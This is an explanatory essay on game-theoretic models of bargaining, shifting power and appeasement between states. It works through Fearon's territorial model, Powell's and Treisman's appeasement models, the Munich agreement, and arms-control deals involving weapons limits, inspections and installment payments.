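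Who starts ahead therefore matters a great deal when offense dominates but very little when defense does. Fearon predicted from this that periods of offense dominance should leave fewer and larger states, while periods of defense dominance should help regions that want to secede. If nuclear weapons favor defense among the great powers, as many scholars think, existing states should now be under more pressure to break up. He acknowledged that this prediction stretches his model, which has only two states and so can't include alliances.

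### If side 1 doesn't make all the demands

All these paths assume that side 1 makes demands and side 2 can only accept them or fight. Fearon tested how much this assumption matters by allowing any form of bargaining in which both sides can choose war in every round. He considered only peaceful paths that move in one direction.

He called a side "dissatisfied" with a division if it would rather fight than live with that division forever. Territory can't peacefully move away from a dissatisfied side, because that side would do better to fight immediately, before its odds got worse. At most one side can be dissatisfied at a time, so this often determines which way territory must move to keep the peace.

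Suppose both sides have a war cost of 0.5. On the defense-dominant curve, side 1 is dissatisfied when it holds less than 0.4, and side 2 is dissatisfied when side 1 holds more than 0.6, except at the very ends of the range. Bargaining brings side 1's holdings into the zone between 0.4 and 0.6 and keeps them there, whichever side makes the offers. If side 1 has the right to make demands, it ends up with 0.6, the top of that zone.

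On the offense-dominant curve, the larger side is dissatisfied. Side 1 wants to fight when it holds more than 0.55, and side 2 wants to fight when side 1 holds less than 0.45. Outside the narrow range between these values, the larger side absorbs the smaller one under any rules. Within the range, both sides find the division acceptable, and Fearon conjectured that the division would last if every change required both sides' consent.

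When *p*(*x*) = *x*, neither side is ever dissatisfied, since its chance of winning is never greater than its share. Side 1 ends up with everything only because it alone makes demands. If side 2 made them instead, it would end up with everything, and under other rules almost any outcome is possible. So the hundred-round elimination is the least robust of the three results. To judge a real concession, it's more useful to ask whether the rival has more power than its present share suggests, and whether the concession would narrow or widen that gap.

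### A river between two capitals

The peaceful result requires *p* to be continuous. In Fearon's example of a failure, a river at the halfway point separates two states. Each has a good defense as long as it holds its own bank. If either loses any part of its bank, the other can cross and conquer it quickly.

Suppose the border runs along the river and side 1 is somewhat better at turning resources into military strength, so it has a 60% chance of winning a war. If δ is 0.9 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.5, fighting is worth 5.5 to side 1 and keeping its half of the territory forever is worth only 5, so it will fight unless it gets more. Side 2 expects 3.5 from a war. If it gives up even a narrow strip on its own bank, it will keep about half the territory for one round, worth 0.5, and then lose everything. Side 2 does better by fighting, so it refuses to give up the strip and side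 1 attacks.

Both sides would have been better off with a division of 0.6 to 0.4, worth 6 to side 1 and 4 to side 2. But that division would put side 1 across the river, where it could demand the rest, and nothing could hold it to a promise not to. If side 1's power had grown smoothly with its share, it could have asked for a slice small enough for side 2 to accept, but at the river even the smallest slice gives side 1 the whole jump in power.

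In the same example, side 2 would refuse even if crossing the river raised side 1's chance of winning only from 60% to 62%. Powell pointed out that this result would matter a great deal if it held generally, because rivers and mountains make at least small jumps likely, but he found that it doesn't. The result depends partly on Fearon's assumption that war has a one-time cost, which becomes trivial next to the stakes when both sides are very patient. If war instead destroys a lasting share of the prize, the outcome depends on who makes the offers. A dissatisfied side that also makes the demands, like side 1 here, can still provoke a war over a jump of any size, because it leaves its rival none of the savings from peace. If the side giving ground makes the offers, it keeps those savings. The jump then has to be as large as an outside shift would need to be to cause war, which is 25 percentage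 points when war destroys 20% of the prize.

Fearon named mountain ranges, lines of border fortifications and "strategic" territory such as the Golan Heights as places where a jump might occur. The Golan is high ground between Israel and Syria, and its military value is far out of proportion to its size. Powell uses the 1967 dispute over it as an example of bargaining over a source of power. Neither shows that a jump caused the Six-Day War, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it. A jump might also exist only in leaders' minds. Fearon credits R. Harrison Wagner with suggesting that people may believe they have a chance with what they hold now and none if they give up any more, rather than thinking in smooth probabilities.

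A jump alone does not cause war. If side 1 had only an even chance at the river, it would value war at 4.5 and its present half at 5. Side 2 would still refuse to give up the far bank, but side 1 would not fight over it. Fearon used this to repair an old argument that imbalances of power cause wars. Critics had asked why the weaker state would not just make concessions to satisfy the stronger one. He answered that it may be unable to, if the smallest concession that would prevent war would also destroy its ability to resist the next demand. He found that when two states are equally good at turning resources into strength, this danger arises at moderate imbalances. Near equality, neither side wants to fight, and at extreme imbalances, the weaker state has too little left to be worth a war.

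### Goods that come in lumps

The model also applies only if the sides can divide the good into small pieces. A single island may be impossible to share, and a parliament can choose among only a few electoral systems. Each concession then moves the odds by a fixed amount, which has much the same effect as a jump.

The side under pressure can be safer when territory changes hands only in large pieces. In the case where *p*(*x*) = *x* and each side holds half, suppose the territory comes in pieces of 0.1. If side 2 gives up one piece, it will have 0.4, worth 4 even if side 1 never asks for more. War is worth 4.5, so side 2 can credibly refuse. Side 1 also values war at 4.5, less than the 5 it gets from its present half, so it leaves the border alone and never begins the salami tactics that would have eliminated side 2.

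The same refusal to concede causes war when the rival is dissatisfied. Suppose defense dominates, side 1 holds 0.3 and has a 40% chance of winning a war, and the smallest possible slice is 0.02. At a discount factor of 0.9, conceding a slice is worth at least 5.54 to side 2 and fighting is worth 5.5, so side 2 concedes. At 0.99, fighting is worth 59.5 and conceding only 58.6, so side 2 refuses, and side 1 attacks because it would rather fight than stay at 0.3.

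Greater patience can turn a peaceful bargain into a war. A side that gives way gets one more peaceful round on its remaining territory, but it is weaker in every round after that, and a patient side gives those later rounds more weight. Fearon showed that however thin the smallest slice of territory is, players who are patient enough will fight over it whenever one of them is dissatisfied. Far-sighted leaders are therefore not always easier to bargain with.

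### The slippery slope of concession

*The Slippery Slope of Concession* (Hirshleifer, Boldrin and Levine, 2009) showed that the likely loser can always avoid a wasteful conflict by making a series of small concessions, if both sides have common knowledge and discount the future equally. Common knowledge means that both sides hold the same beliefs about a conflict and each knows that the other does. The series is time-consistent, so neither side will want to abandon it partway.

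Their result shows that the sides can avoid conflict, not that they will. In slides on an earlier version of the model, Hirshleifer, Boldrin and Levine (2005) had both players announce their demands at the same time and fight if the demands were incompatible. Each player may then expect the other to demand everything, and do the same because it prefers fighting to surrender. According to the slides, more realistic bargaining might rule this out. The slides give the gradual extension of the vote in England as an example of successful small concessions.

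If the sides hold different beliefs, there may be no concession that satisfies both. In that case, like the two optimists described earlier, they together expect more from a war than there is to divide. Spreading the concessions over many rounds does not help, because the total stays the same. Uncertainty about what the rival wants creates further problems.

Unequal patience can cause war even when both sides agree on the odds of winning. In the slides, the danger arises when an impatient side expects to gain from fighting and a patient side expects to lose. The impatient side wants large concessions soon, but the patient side cares about its distant future, so it will give up a source of power only very slowly.

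For example, suppose defense dominates again and side 1 holds 0.2 of the territory, with a 35% chance of winning a war. Side 1 has a discount factor of 0.5 and a war cost of 0.1, so war is worth 0.6 to it and its present share only 0.4. To stay at peace, it needs to gain about 0.067 in the first round and more later. Side 2 has a discount factor of 0.99 and a war cost of 0.5. If side 1 makes all the demands, side 2 will fight rather than concede more than about 0.003. Better bargaining rules would not prevent war, because even if side 1 took only the minimum it needed in each round to stay at peace, side 2 would get about 60 from peace, compared with 64.5 from war.

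Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020), in *Stall Wars*, cite a 2011 model by Chadefaux that also finds war when the sides are not equally patient and today's bargain affects their odds of winning a later war. They think theorists assume equal patience for convenience, with little evidence for it. Stable autocrats can often plan further ahead than elected leaders, while a ruler who fears a coup may care only about the next few months. If they are right, Fearon's peaceful result is seriously limited, because it also assumes a common discount factor.

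Hirshleifer and colleagues also point to obstacles in the concessions themselves. If every concession takes a fixed amount of effort, such as negotiating a new treaty or winning a fight in parliament, making hundreds of tiny ones is impractical. Some concessions are also hard to divide, which is how they explain the failure at Munich in 1938. Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the mountainous border region that Czechoslovakia needed for its defense. Once Germany had it, its next demand was for the whole country. On this reading, the problem was that the concession was too large, whereas people usually conclude from Munich that appeasement does not work. The explanation fits the model, but it leaves largely open whether Hitler would have stopped at any series of smaller concessions.

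## Judging whether the rival will stop asking

In 1938 British leaders did not know whether Hitler would stop asking once he had enough. In most of the models so far, each side knows what the other wants, so this kind of doubt does not arise.

A rival has limited aims if some concession, short of everything, would leave it preferring peace to a fight for more. It has unlimited aims if no such concession exists. A rival with limited aims may still want more but think it isn't worth a war. Its limit can therefore rise as it grows stronger and its prospects in war improve. According to an essay in The American Interest (2018), a dissatisfied rising power defines its interests more broadly as its strength grows. A concession that adds to a rival's power may raise the limit that the conceding side hoped to reach.

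The rival's aims don't always change what the declining side should do. In Fearon's model, the declining side gives way to salami tactics even when it knows they will leave it with nothing. But when power shifts faster or the demands are larger, it can do better by fighting a rival that will never stop asking, so it needs to know whether its rival will stop.

### Conceding to find out

*Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) models this problem with Britain in the 1930s in mind. A declining state is unsure whether a rising state's aims are limited or unlimited. It would rather meet limited demands than go to war, but if the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight now than later, when it will be weaker. Standing firm early leaves it stronger if war comes but raises the risk of an unnecessary war. Powell found that the declining state generally tries to appease its rival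 with a series of concessions. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) describes this as giving up some strategic advantage for a chance to learn what the adversary wants.

These numbers are illustrative, not Powell's. Side B holds a prize worth 100 and has a 60% chance of winning a war over it. B would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it won, so fighting now is worth 50 to B. Side A demands the prize one slice at a time, each worth 10, and will fight if B refuses. B's chance of winning falls by five percentage points each time it gives up a slice. B thinks there is a 30% chance that A wants only one slice, a 20% chance that it wants two, a 5% chance that it wants three and a 45% chance that it wants the whole prize.

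| A's demand | Chance that this slice satisfies A | Value to B of fighting now | Value to B of conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First slice | 30% | 50 | 63 |
| Second slice | 29% | 45 | 51 |
| Third slice | 10% | 40 | 38.5 |

B concedes twice and fights at the third demand. Conceding a third time would give it a 10% chance of ending up with 70 in peace instead of the 40 it expects from war, an average gain of 3. But it would also have a 90% chance of having to fight anyway with its prospects reduced by 5, an average loss of 4.5. B should keep conceding as long as the expected gain from satisfying A is larger than the expected loss from fighting later.

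The chance that A wants everything rises with each new demand, from 45% at the start to 64% when it asks for a second slice and 90% when it asks for a third. Even so, one in ten of the wars that B ends up fighting is unnecessary, because A wanted only three slices. If B had fought at the first demand, 55% of its wars would have been unnecessary.

The example counts only the final division of the prize. If B also valued the years of peace before a war, it would be more willing to concede and might give up the third slice too.

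### What a test concession is worth

In that example, B lost the same amount of strength with every slice. But B can often choose what to offer, and two concessions of equal value can shift the balance of power by very different amounts.

In a second example, A wants either 20 of B's 100 or all of it. B can offer a farming province or a line of border forts, each worth 20 to both sides. Losing the province lowers B's chance of winning a war from 60% to 55%, while losing the forts lowers it to 35%. If A wants only 20, either offer satisfies it and B keeps 80. If A wants everything, it asks for the rest and B fights at its new odds, which gives B 45 after losing the province but only 25 after losing the forts.

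| Chance that A's aims are limited | Fight now | Offer the province | Offer the forts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 48.5 | 30.5 |
| 30% | 50 | 55.5 | 41.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 62.5 | 52.5 |

B should offer the province if it thinks there is more than about a 14% chance that A can be satisfied, but the forts only if that chance is above 45%. A quite suspicious government can therefore reasonably test its rival by offering something that adds little to the rival's power, but it would be reckless to hand over its defenses.

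A test of this kind works only if the gift would satisfy a limited rival. If B offers a token worth 2, A will ask for more whatever its aims are, and B will learn nothing. A satisfactory gift is harder to find when a limited rival wants the forts themselves, perhaps because it fears an attack. Stalin may have requested the Finnish islands for this reason, and farmland elsewhere would not have made Leningrad any safer.

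### Why a rival may look satisfied

So far, an A with unlimited aims has revealed them by asking for more at once, but it may do better to wait. Suppose A's army is growing and in one more round B's chance of winning a war will fall to 20%. If A accepts the province and immediately asks for the rest, it faces a war that B has a 55% chance of winning. If A instead claims to be satisfied and asks a round later, B can expect only 10 from fighting. When an A with unlimited aims would wait like this, offering the province makes sense only if the chance that A's aims are limited is above 57%, compared with 14% when it would ask at once.

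A rival's silence is also weaker evidence of limited aims than it looks, because a rival with unlimited aims may stay quiet too. If B starts out thinking that limited and unlimited aims are equally likely, and half of all unlimited rivals would stay quiet, a round without demands raises the chance of limited aims only to 67%. If all of them would stay quiet, the chance remains 50%.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) describes a situation in which resolved states imitate unresolved ones to catch the other side unprepared. Most signaling models involve the opposite bluff, in which a weak side gains by sounding strong. Trager points to related work by Ritter on secret alliances. A secret alliance deters nobody, but states sometimes keep an alliance secret anyway so that possible enemies won't take countermeasures.

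Stalling can serve the same purpose. In the model in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong 2023), rising states drag out negotiations while they arm or look for allies. Some delays are unavoidable, and the other side can't reliably tell these from deliberate ones. It would attack over a deliberate delay but doesn't want to start a war over an unavoidable one, so the rising state can sometimes complete the shift peacefully. *Salami Tactics* (2021) likewise lists the ability to calm fears of future predation among five conditions that make it attractive to take a little at a time. The others are that retaliation would be damaging, reversal is unlikely, the seizures are easy to carry out, and there is more to gain afterward.

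An A with unlimited aims benefits from pretending to be satisfied only if it grows stronger while it waits. If A isn't growing stronger for other reasons, and the province adds little to its strength, it gains nothing by keeping quiet and will soon make its next demand. If B gives up forts instead, A needs time to man them and has a reason to seem content until it has done so. A gift that adds little to A's power therefore does B less harm if B has misjudged A, and B is more likely to discover its mistake while it can still act on it.

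### Paying one challenger while others watch

A state that is sure of one rival's aims may still worry about what others will conclude from a concession. Treisman traces this worry to Athens, whose envoys told the people of Melos that Athens's subjects would see friendship with Melos as a sign of weakness. Machiavelli warned that yielding to a threat usually brings further demands, but added that a state with several enemies may be wise to buy one off.

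Economists formalized the case against concessions in the "chain-store paradox," a puzzle about whether a monopolist should start a ruinous price war to scare off later competitors. Treisman adapts it to politics with a model in which a central power expects a payment from each of two challengers in turn, such as taxes from two provinces. The center is either strong or weak, and only the center knows which. If a challenger refuses to pay, a strong center can take the payment by force, while a weak one gets nothing by fighting. A fight costs each side a fixed amount.

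Suppose the payment is 15, a fight costs 10, and the chance that the center is strong is 75%. If a weak center fights the first challenger, it loses 10 but conceals its weakness. The second challenger then expects to lose 18.75 by refusing, because it has a 75% chance of losing both the payment and the cost of a fight. It pays 15 instead, so the weak center gains 5 overall. The first challenger can foresee that even a weak center would fight, so it pays too. Here a concession would invite more challenges, because only a weak center would make one.

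In general, let *t* be the payment, *k* the cost of a fight and π the chance that the center is strong. Fighting to protect a reputation can deter challengers reliably if

*k* ≤ *t* ≤ *k*π/(1 − π),

which in the example means a payment between 10 and 30. If the payment is smaller, not even a strong center would fight over it. If it is larger, the challengers have too much at stake for a doubtful threat to stop them.

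The result changes when fighting uses up resources. Suppose that after one fight a strong center can seize only half as much in the next. After fighting the first challenger, it could take only 7.5 from the second at a cost of 10, so it wouldn't fight again. The second challenger knows this and refuses to pay. If the center concedes to the first challenger instead, it keeps its full strength. The second challenger then faces the same 75% chance of a costly defeat as before, so it pays. A strong center gets 15 by conceding once and 5 by fighting. A weak center makes the same concession, so nobody can infer weakness from it.

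Whether a concession saves strength or attracts more challengers depends on how much a fight would weaken the center and how strong the center already looks. If a fight divides what the center can later seize by *a*, fighting can't reliably deter the second challenger when *a* is greater than 2π (1.5 in the example). Conceding works only if onlookers start out believing that the center is more likely strong than weak. Otherwise, the second challenger will refuse to pay anyway.

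A concession in one dispute is also weak evidence of how a state will act in another where the stakes or costs of fighting differ. Treisman thinks Margaret Thatcher had a point when she said that failing to defend the Falklands might prompt challenges in Gibraltar and Belize, where the stakes were similar. He is less persuaded by Ronald Reagan's claim that American credibility everywhere depended on defeating the Sandinistas in Nicaragua. In his reading, selective concessions slowed the breakup of the British Empire, while Spain under Philip IV sped up its decline by fighting for its reputation regardless of cost.

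Treisman allows that it can be rational to appease even a rival whose long-run aims are unlimited, provided each demand is limited, because the state survives longer if it can still deter everyone else. Appeasing is never rational if the rival means to destroy the state in a single round. His argument doesn't depend on learning about the first challenger or on changing its aims.

The first challenger in Treisman's model moves only once, so it can't use what it has gained to make a second demand. The center's strength therefore depends only on whether the center fights. When the payment is a source of power, though, the center may lose more strength by paying than it saves by avoiding a fight. Powell's model, as Treisman points out, leaves out reputation because it has a single rival and no onlookers.

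### What Britain gave up at Munich

The Munich agreement shifted military power to Germany because the Sudetenland contained Czechoslovakia's main border fortifications, which Germany received without a battle. Much of the arms industry, including the Škoda works at Plzeň, stayed in Czechoslovak hands until March 1939, when Germany occupied the Czech lands and took the factories along with the disbanded army's tanks and guns. The Czechoslovak divisions never joined the German side, but Britain and France could no longer count on them to tie down German troops in the east.

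Hitler's public demand concerned the German speakers of the Sudetenland, many of whom lived in the same border districts as Czechoslovakia's fortifications. Britain could hardly meet even this limited demand without also giving him a military advantage.

British officials knew that Hitler's aims might be larger. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, was ready to believe that Austria and the Sudeten Germans might be only a first step in an eastward expansion, but he warned against rushing to that conclusion. In his later work on commitment, Powell calls the British and French concessions of these years "screening", meaning a series of increasingly generous offers that sorts rivals by how much it takes to satisfy them.

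British leaders learned more from the occupation of March 1939 than from Munich, because Hitler could not present the occupation as a rescue of German speakers. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to Chamberlain that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Britain's position resembled B's at the third demand, when B has learned enough to fight but is weaker than when it started.

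Powell considers another reading, in which Hitler misjudged Britain. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler could reasonably doubt that it would fight for Poland. Powell accepts that this fits the events of 1939, including the quiet months after war was declared. He finds Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 much harder to explain this way, because by then Hitler had far less reason to doubt British resolve.

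*Appeasement Reconsidered* (Record 2005) concludes that Hitler could be neither appeased nor deterred, since he wanted to overthrow the European balance of power and knew he couldn't do so without war. If so, no concession could have secured a lasting peace, though Record stresses that this is clear only in hindsight. He also argues that most aggressors have limited territorial aims, and that American presidents from Truman to George W. Bush were wrong to treat later opponents as new Hitlers. Anyone estimating the chance that a rival can be satisfied should therefore be wary of basing the estimate on the 1930s. In the second illustration, a government that put this chance at 10% because of Munich would go to war, whereas at 30% it would offer the province.

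### Wishful thinking or buying time

All of this assumes that British leaders hoped Hitler would stop. *Guilty Men*, which three journalists wrote under a pseudonym in the summer of 1940, was an early and influential attack on those leaders. Peden recounts in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Historians* that the journalists condemned Chamberlain for trusting Hitler and failing to rearm adequately.

In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) distinguish three purposes a state may have in making concessions. It may want to resolve a rival's grievances, to settle a lesser threat so that it can concentrate on a greater one, or to buy time to rearm or find allies. They argue that British policy toward Germany was mainly an attempt to buy time. In their account, British leaders believed by the Rhineland crisis of 1936 that the military balance had tipped toward Germany, and they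 expected rearmament to reverse it by the end of the decade. These leaders understood the Nazi threat and didn't expect concessions to prevent an eventual war.

If this is right, Powell's 1996 model describes a different problem from the one British leaders thought they faced. In the model, a declining state wants to fight a rival with unlimited demands as early as possible. But a state that expects to grow stronger has reason to delay the war, so it can sensibly make concessions even to a rival it is certain will never stop asking.

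Chamberlain's conduct after Munich is hard to reconcile with this account. Bouverie (2019) writes in *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?* that Halifax and other ministers urged him to increase rearmament, but he refused to speed it up because he believed he had brought back peace. Cadogan's note also shows that he, a senior official, had not yet made up his mind about Hitler. The evidence fits a divided government better than a single plan, with some ministers buying time and Chamberlain hoping he wouldn't need it.

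Even as a way to buy time, Munich helped Britain only if British rearmament, together with any allies Britain gained, outweighed Germany's gains. Germany was arming during the same months, and it gained the fortifications and later the Czech factories and weapons.

According to the National WWII Museum's *Sympathy for the Neville*, Britain also had three challengers (Germany in Europe, Italy in the Mediterranean and Japan in Asia), and war with any of them would probably have drawn in the others. Treisman expects concessions to make sense under these conditions. But his reasoning best supports conceding to a challenger that can do little with its gains, and Germany was the best placed of the three to turn gains into military strength.

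## Choosing terms that keep a transfer from being turned into force

A government that is unsure of its rival's aims can still choose terms that make those aims matter less. At Munich, Britain and France had little beyond Hitler's word to protect them against his next demand. Theorists have looked for firmer safeguards, such as a cut in the rival's weapons, inspections, payments that stop if the peace breaks down, an outside army, or a share of political power.

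### Bargaining over the weapons themselves

A rising side that can't credibly promise restraint can give up some of the strength it would need to break the promise. Fearon mentioned this remedy briefly, and *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) works out when it succeeds. In the model, two sides divide a territory and a stock of military resources, so an offer can combine land with weapons. Each side's share of the military resources sets its odds of winning in the next round.

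In the earlier two-period example, B's chance of winning was about to fall from 80% to 30%, and A couldn't offer enough to prevent a war. Now suppose A can scrap some of its weapons today and can't replace them by tomorrow. If it scraps enough to keep B's chance from falling below 40%, B can get as much from peace as from fighting. If A will be able to make a take-it-or-leave-it demand tomorrow, it has to scrap more, enough to keep B's chance at 60%. Either way A gains by disarming, because it gets 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it would get from a war.

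This works however large or fast the shift is, because A could always restore today's odds if necessary, and without a shift there is always some deal. Chadefaux concludes that a shift in power between two states can't explain a war by itself, and that something must also have kept them from trading weapons.

States do make trades of this kind. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy that would soon have overtaken Britain's. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it agreed to limits and destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux quotes a British official who wrote in 1927 that war between the two countries would be futile but not "unthinkable."

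The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, regulated sources of power rather than weapons. France, West Germany and their partners put coal and steel, both essential to war, under a common authority that could monitor the two industries and impose fines. The authority had no troops, but any sustained violation would have warned the other members early. Germany could also keep growing, which the Treaty of Versailles had made difficult.

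Chadefaux thinks such bargains are more common than they look, because a state that expects its growth to alarm a neighbor may quietly limit that growth. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid alarming Britain. The argument is plausible but hard to test, since almost any arms program a state never started could count as evidence for it.

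The remedy works only if a side can give up the right amount of strength. Morale, training and knowledge are hard to hand over. Chadefaux considers this a small problem, because skill can't win wars without equipment, and a side can give up more equipment to compensate. But a state that scraps its weapons and keeps its engineers can rebuild. A first nuclear weapon poses a different problem because the strength it adds comes all at once. The rising side may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that it must then fear the rival.

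A state also gives up more by disarming when the source of its power is useful in peacetime. The basic model assumes that the source of power, like a cannon, has no other use. But money and territory can be used for either consumption or military power, and China, for example, might refuse to slow its economy to reassure its neighbors. Unequal patience can then cause war, as it can in Fearon's model of bargaining over territory. Chadefaux sees the most danger when a patient autocracy is declining and an impatient democracy is rising, but he admits that a government's patience is hard to observe.

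A third state can make a state unwilling to disarm. Suppose B lies between A and C, and C is declining. To keep the peace with C, B has to give it territory that B also relies on for strength against A. If this deal would leave A with a 60% chance of beating B, B may prefer to fight C first. Suppose B has a 70% chance of winning that war, and A's chance of beating B afterward would be 30% if B won and 70% if B lost. A's chance would then be 42% on average, and B starts the war if B and C's combined losses in it would be less than about 0.18 of a territory. Chadefaux left alliances out of this model, and an alliance between B and C might remove the problem.

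Leaders must also persuade their own citizens to accept the bargain. In 1930, a gunman tried to kill the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval agreement that the army and the right considered treason. Even a sincere leader can't bind a successor who values weapons for their own sake. But leadership changes and social unrest can also create openings for arms control, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book.

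### Deterring a rival from arming, or paying it not to

In most of the models so far, one side grows stronger either regardless of what anyone does or because of the bargain itself. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) points out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military programs that states choose to start. If B can see A making that choice, the two stay at peace, because A gains nothing by starting a program that B would go to war to stop. A shift large enough to meet Powell's inefficiency condition therefore never begins.

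Secrecy changes this because A may try to finish a weapon before B notices, and B, knowing this, may attack without proof. Suppose B would lose 50 if A finished a weapon, and 10 in a preventive war that was sure to stop it. B does better to attack once it thinks the chance that A is building a weapon is more than 20%. If B attacks at that level of suspicion and its estimates are sound, four out of five of its targets will have no program. If B would lose only 5 in the war, it needs just a 10% suspicion, and nine out of ten targets will have no program. A state that can win with small losses therefore needs very little evidence to justify an attack.

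David Lake, replying on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, saw the model's main innovation as the delay between investing in a weapon and becoming stronger, which gives the other side time to attack.

B can also offer A concessions in exchange for not building. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, studied when such a deal would hold. If A fears a preventive war, or if the weapon costs too much, A won't build and B needn't offer anything. Otherwise, A can credibly threaten to build, and B can offer concessions that make building pointless.

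For example, suppose A can claim 30% of the prize each round without a nuclear weapon and 60% with one. The weapon takes one round to build and costs as much as one round's prize. The discount factor is 0.9, and B would rather let A arm than fight a preventive war. If B keeps giving A only 30%, A will build. If B instead gives A about 49% for as long as it doesn't build, A does just as well by not building. B then keeps 51%, rather than the 40% it would have had once A was armed, because A doesn't have to pay for the weapon.

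A could take one round's payment and build anyway, but the 49% figure already accounts for that. B keeps paying because A would build if the payments stopped. The deal therefore works only while A *remains able* to build, an ability that disarmament would remove. Spaniel's course page, Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, concludes that anyone explaining why a state built nuclear weapons has to explain why this bargain failed.

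One reason, given in the abstract of his talk, Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), is that a state may expect to lose the ability to build later. In the example, suppose this round is A's last chance to build. From the next round on, B will have no reason to give A more than 30%, so nobody can believe a promise of more from B, the side making the payments. Even if B handed over the whole prize this round, A would get 3.7 by holding back and 5.4 by taking the prize and building anyway.

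The bargain can also fail if A wants the weapon for its own sake. In a model by Benson (2012) and a co-author, a state seeking nuclear weapons may be a "normal" type that gains little from having them or a "motivated" type that values them highly. The other side can't tell which type it faces, as Britain couldn't in the 1930s, but payments still work in some circumstances.

### Inspections that expose the side inspected

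Both deterrence and payment depend on B knowing whether A is arming. Inspectors could find this out at a tiny fraction of the cost of a war, but states rarely agree to inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the other things inspectors can learn, since a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack it.

In their model, A agrees not to arm and B rewards it with better terms. Let λ be the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given round, *k* its cost per round, and *G* how much better off A would be with the weapon than if B caught and punished it. Let *S* be the most the deal can add to what A would get without one, and τ the chance that B detects a program that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out discounting, A keeps the deal if

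[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is A's expected loss from cheating, since B learns of a program either by detecting it or when it succeeds. The right side is A's expected gain. If a program has a 10% chance of success and costs 1 a round, *G* is 40 and *S* is 10, B has to catch cheating at least 22% of the time. If *G* is 60, B has to catch it at least 44% of the time. Spies and satellites are sometimes enough for this, but otherwise A has to let inspectors in.

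But inspections may also improve B's prospects in a war. Suppose the total at stake is 100, and B could expect 70 from attacking A after an inspection. If A could expect 35 from expelling the inspectors and arming, the two add up to 105, so no division satisfies both. A deal needs enough inspection to catch cheating but not so much that B would rather attack, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. If inspectors could learn about the banned weapons and nothing else, some level would always work, however tempting it was to cheat.

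Their main example is Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work, and investigators learned about some of it only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. American intelligence agencies therefore took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its programs well.

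Thorough inspections would have had to cover Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programs. Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassination. The United States was meanwhile supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Most of the visits Iraq obstructed involved these sites. American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons, when it was hiding information about Saddam's security.

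Debs and Monteiro, who also apply their model to Iraq, argue that inspections could never have proved that Iraq had no program. Coe and Vaynman disagree, because after the invasion American investigators searched the country thoroughly at modest cost. That search shows that inspectors could have determined whether Iraq had a program, but not that Saddam could have allowed them to, since he had already lost power when it took place.

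Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence that Saddam kept up the doubt to deter Iran, as others have suggested, and plenty of evidence that he did not. Recordings of Saddam's meetings do include discussions of whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. His fear of a coup explains the refusals only if he thought a coup was more likely than an invasion, which his army could not have stopped.

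The same trade-off explains why the Washington treaty limited battleships and left out armies and aircraft. Battleships took years to build and could not be hidden, so the signatories needed no inspectors. But they could not tell a bomber factory from a civilian aircraft plant without going inside. Britain resisted such inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and inspections would have shown that it could not honor the guarantee against Germany that France relied on. Limits are also difficult because, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception*, almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and states don't want to restrict the civilian ones.

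Negotiators can sometimes narrow what inspectors see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realized that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The treaty signed in 1987 limited inspections more tightly. American negotiators had devised a sensor for a missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. A neutral inspector who reports only violations could in principle also keep other information secret, but each side has to trust that the other's spies haven't infiltrated the inspection team.

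### Paying in installments

A rival that has received its full payment has no reason to keep the peace. In Schwarz and Sonin's model (*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, 2004), a weaker side therefore does better to pay a potential attacker a little at a time.

Suppose A expects to gain 20 from attacking B. If B pays 25 at once, A can take the money and attack anyway. If B instead pays 2.5 every round, with a discount factor of 0.9, then after each payment the future payments are worth 22.5. A would lose them by attacking, so it waits. B will keep paying as long as it would lose less by paying than by fighting and it believes that A would attack if the payments stopped. Schwarz and Sonin mention medieval cities that bought peace from stronger neighbors with annual payments.

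The payments may also make A stronger. If each one adds 0.5 to what A expects from a war, a war is worth 23 to A after six payments, and B has to raise the payments. Schwarz and Sonin proved that some stream of payments still keeps the peace if both sides value every unit of wealth equally. This fits Fearon's result that a side can give up everything gradually without a war.

When payments shift power, risk aversion may make peace impossible, even though it makes a one-round deal easier to reach. Gradual concession depends on good early rounds making up for bad later ones. Having had plenty earlier does little to make up for losing the last few units a side badly needs, so that side may fight before it is down to them.

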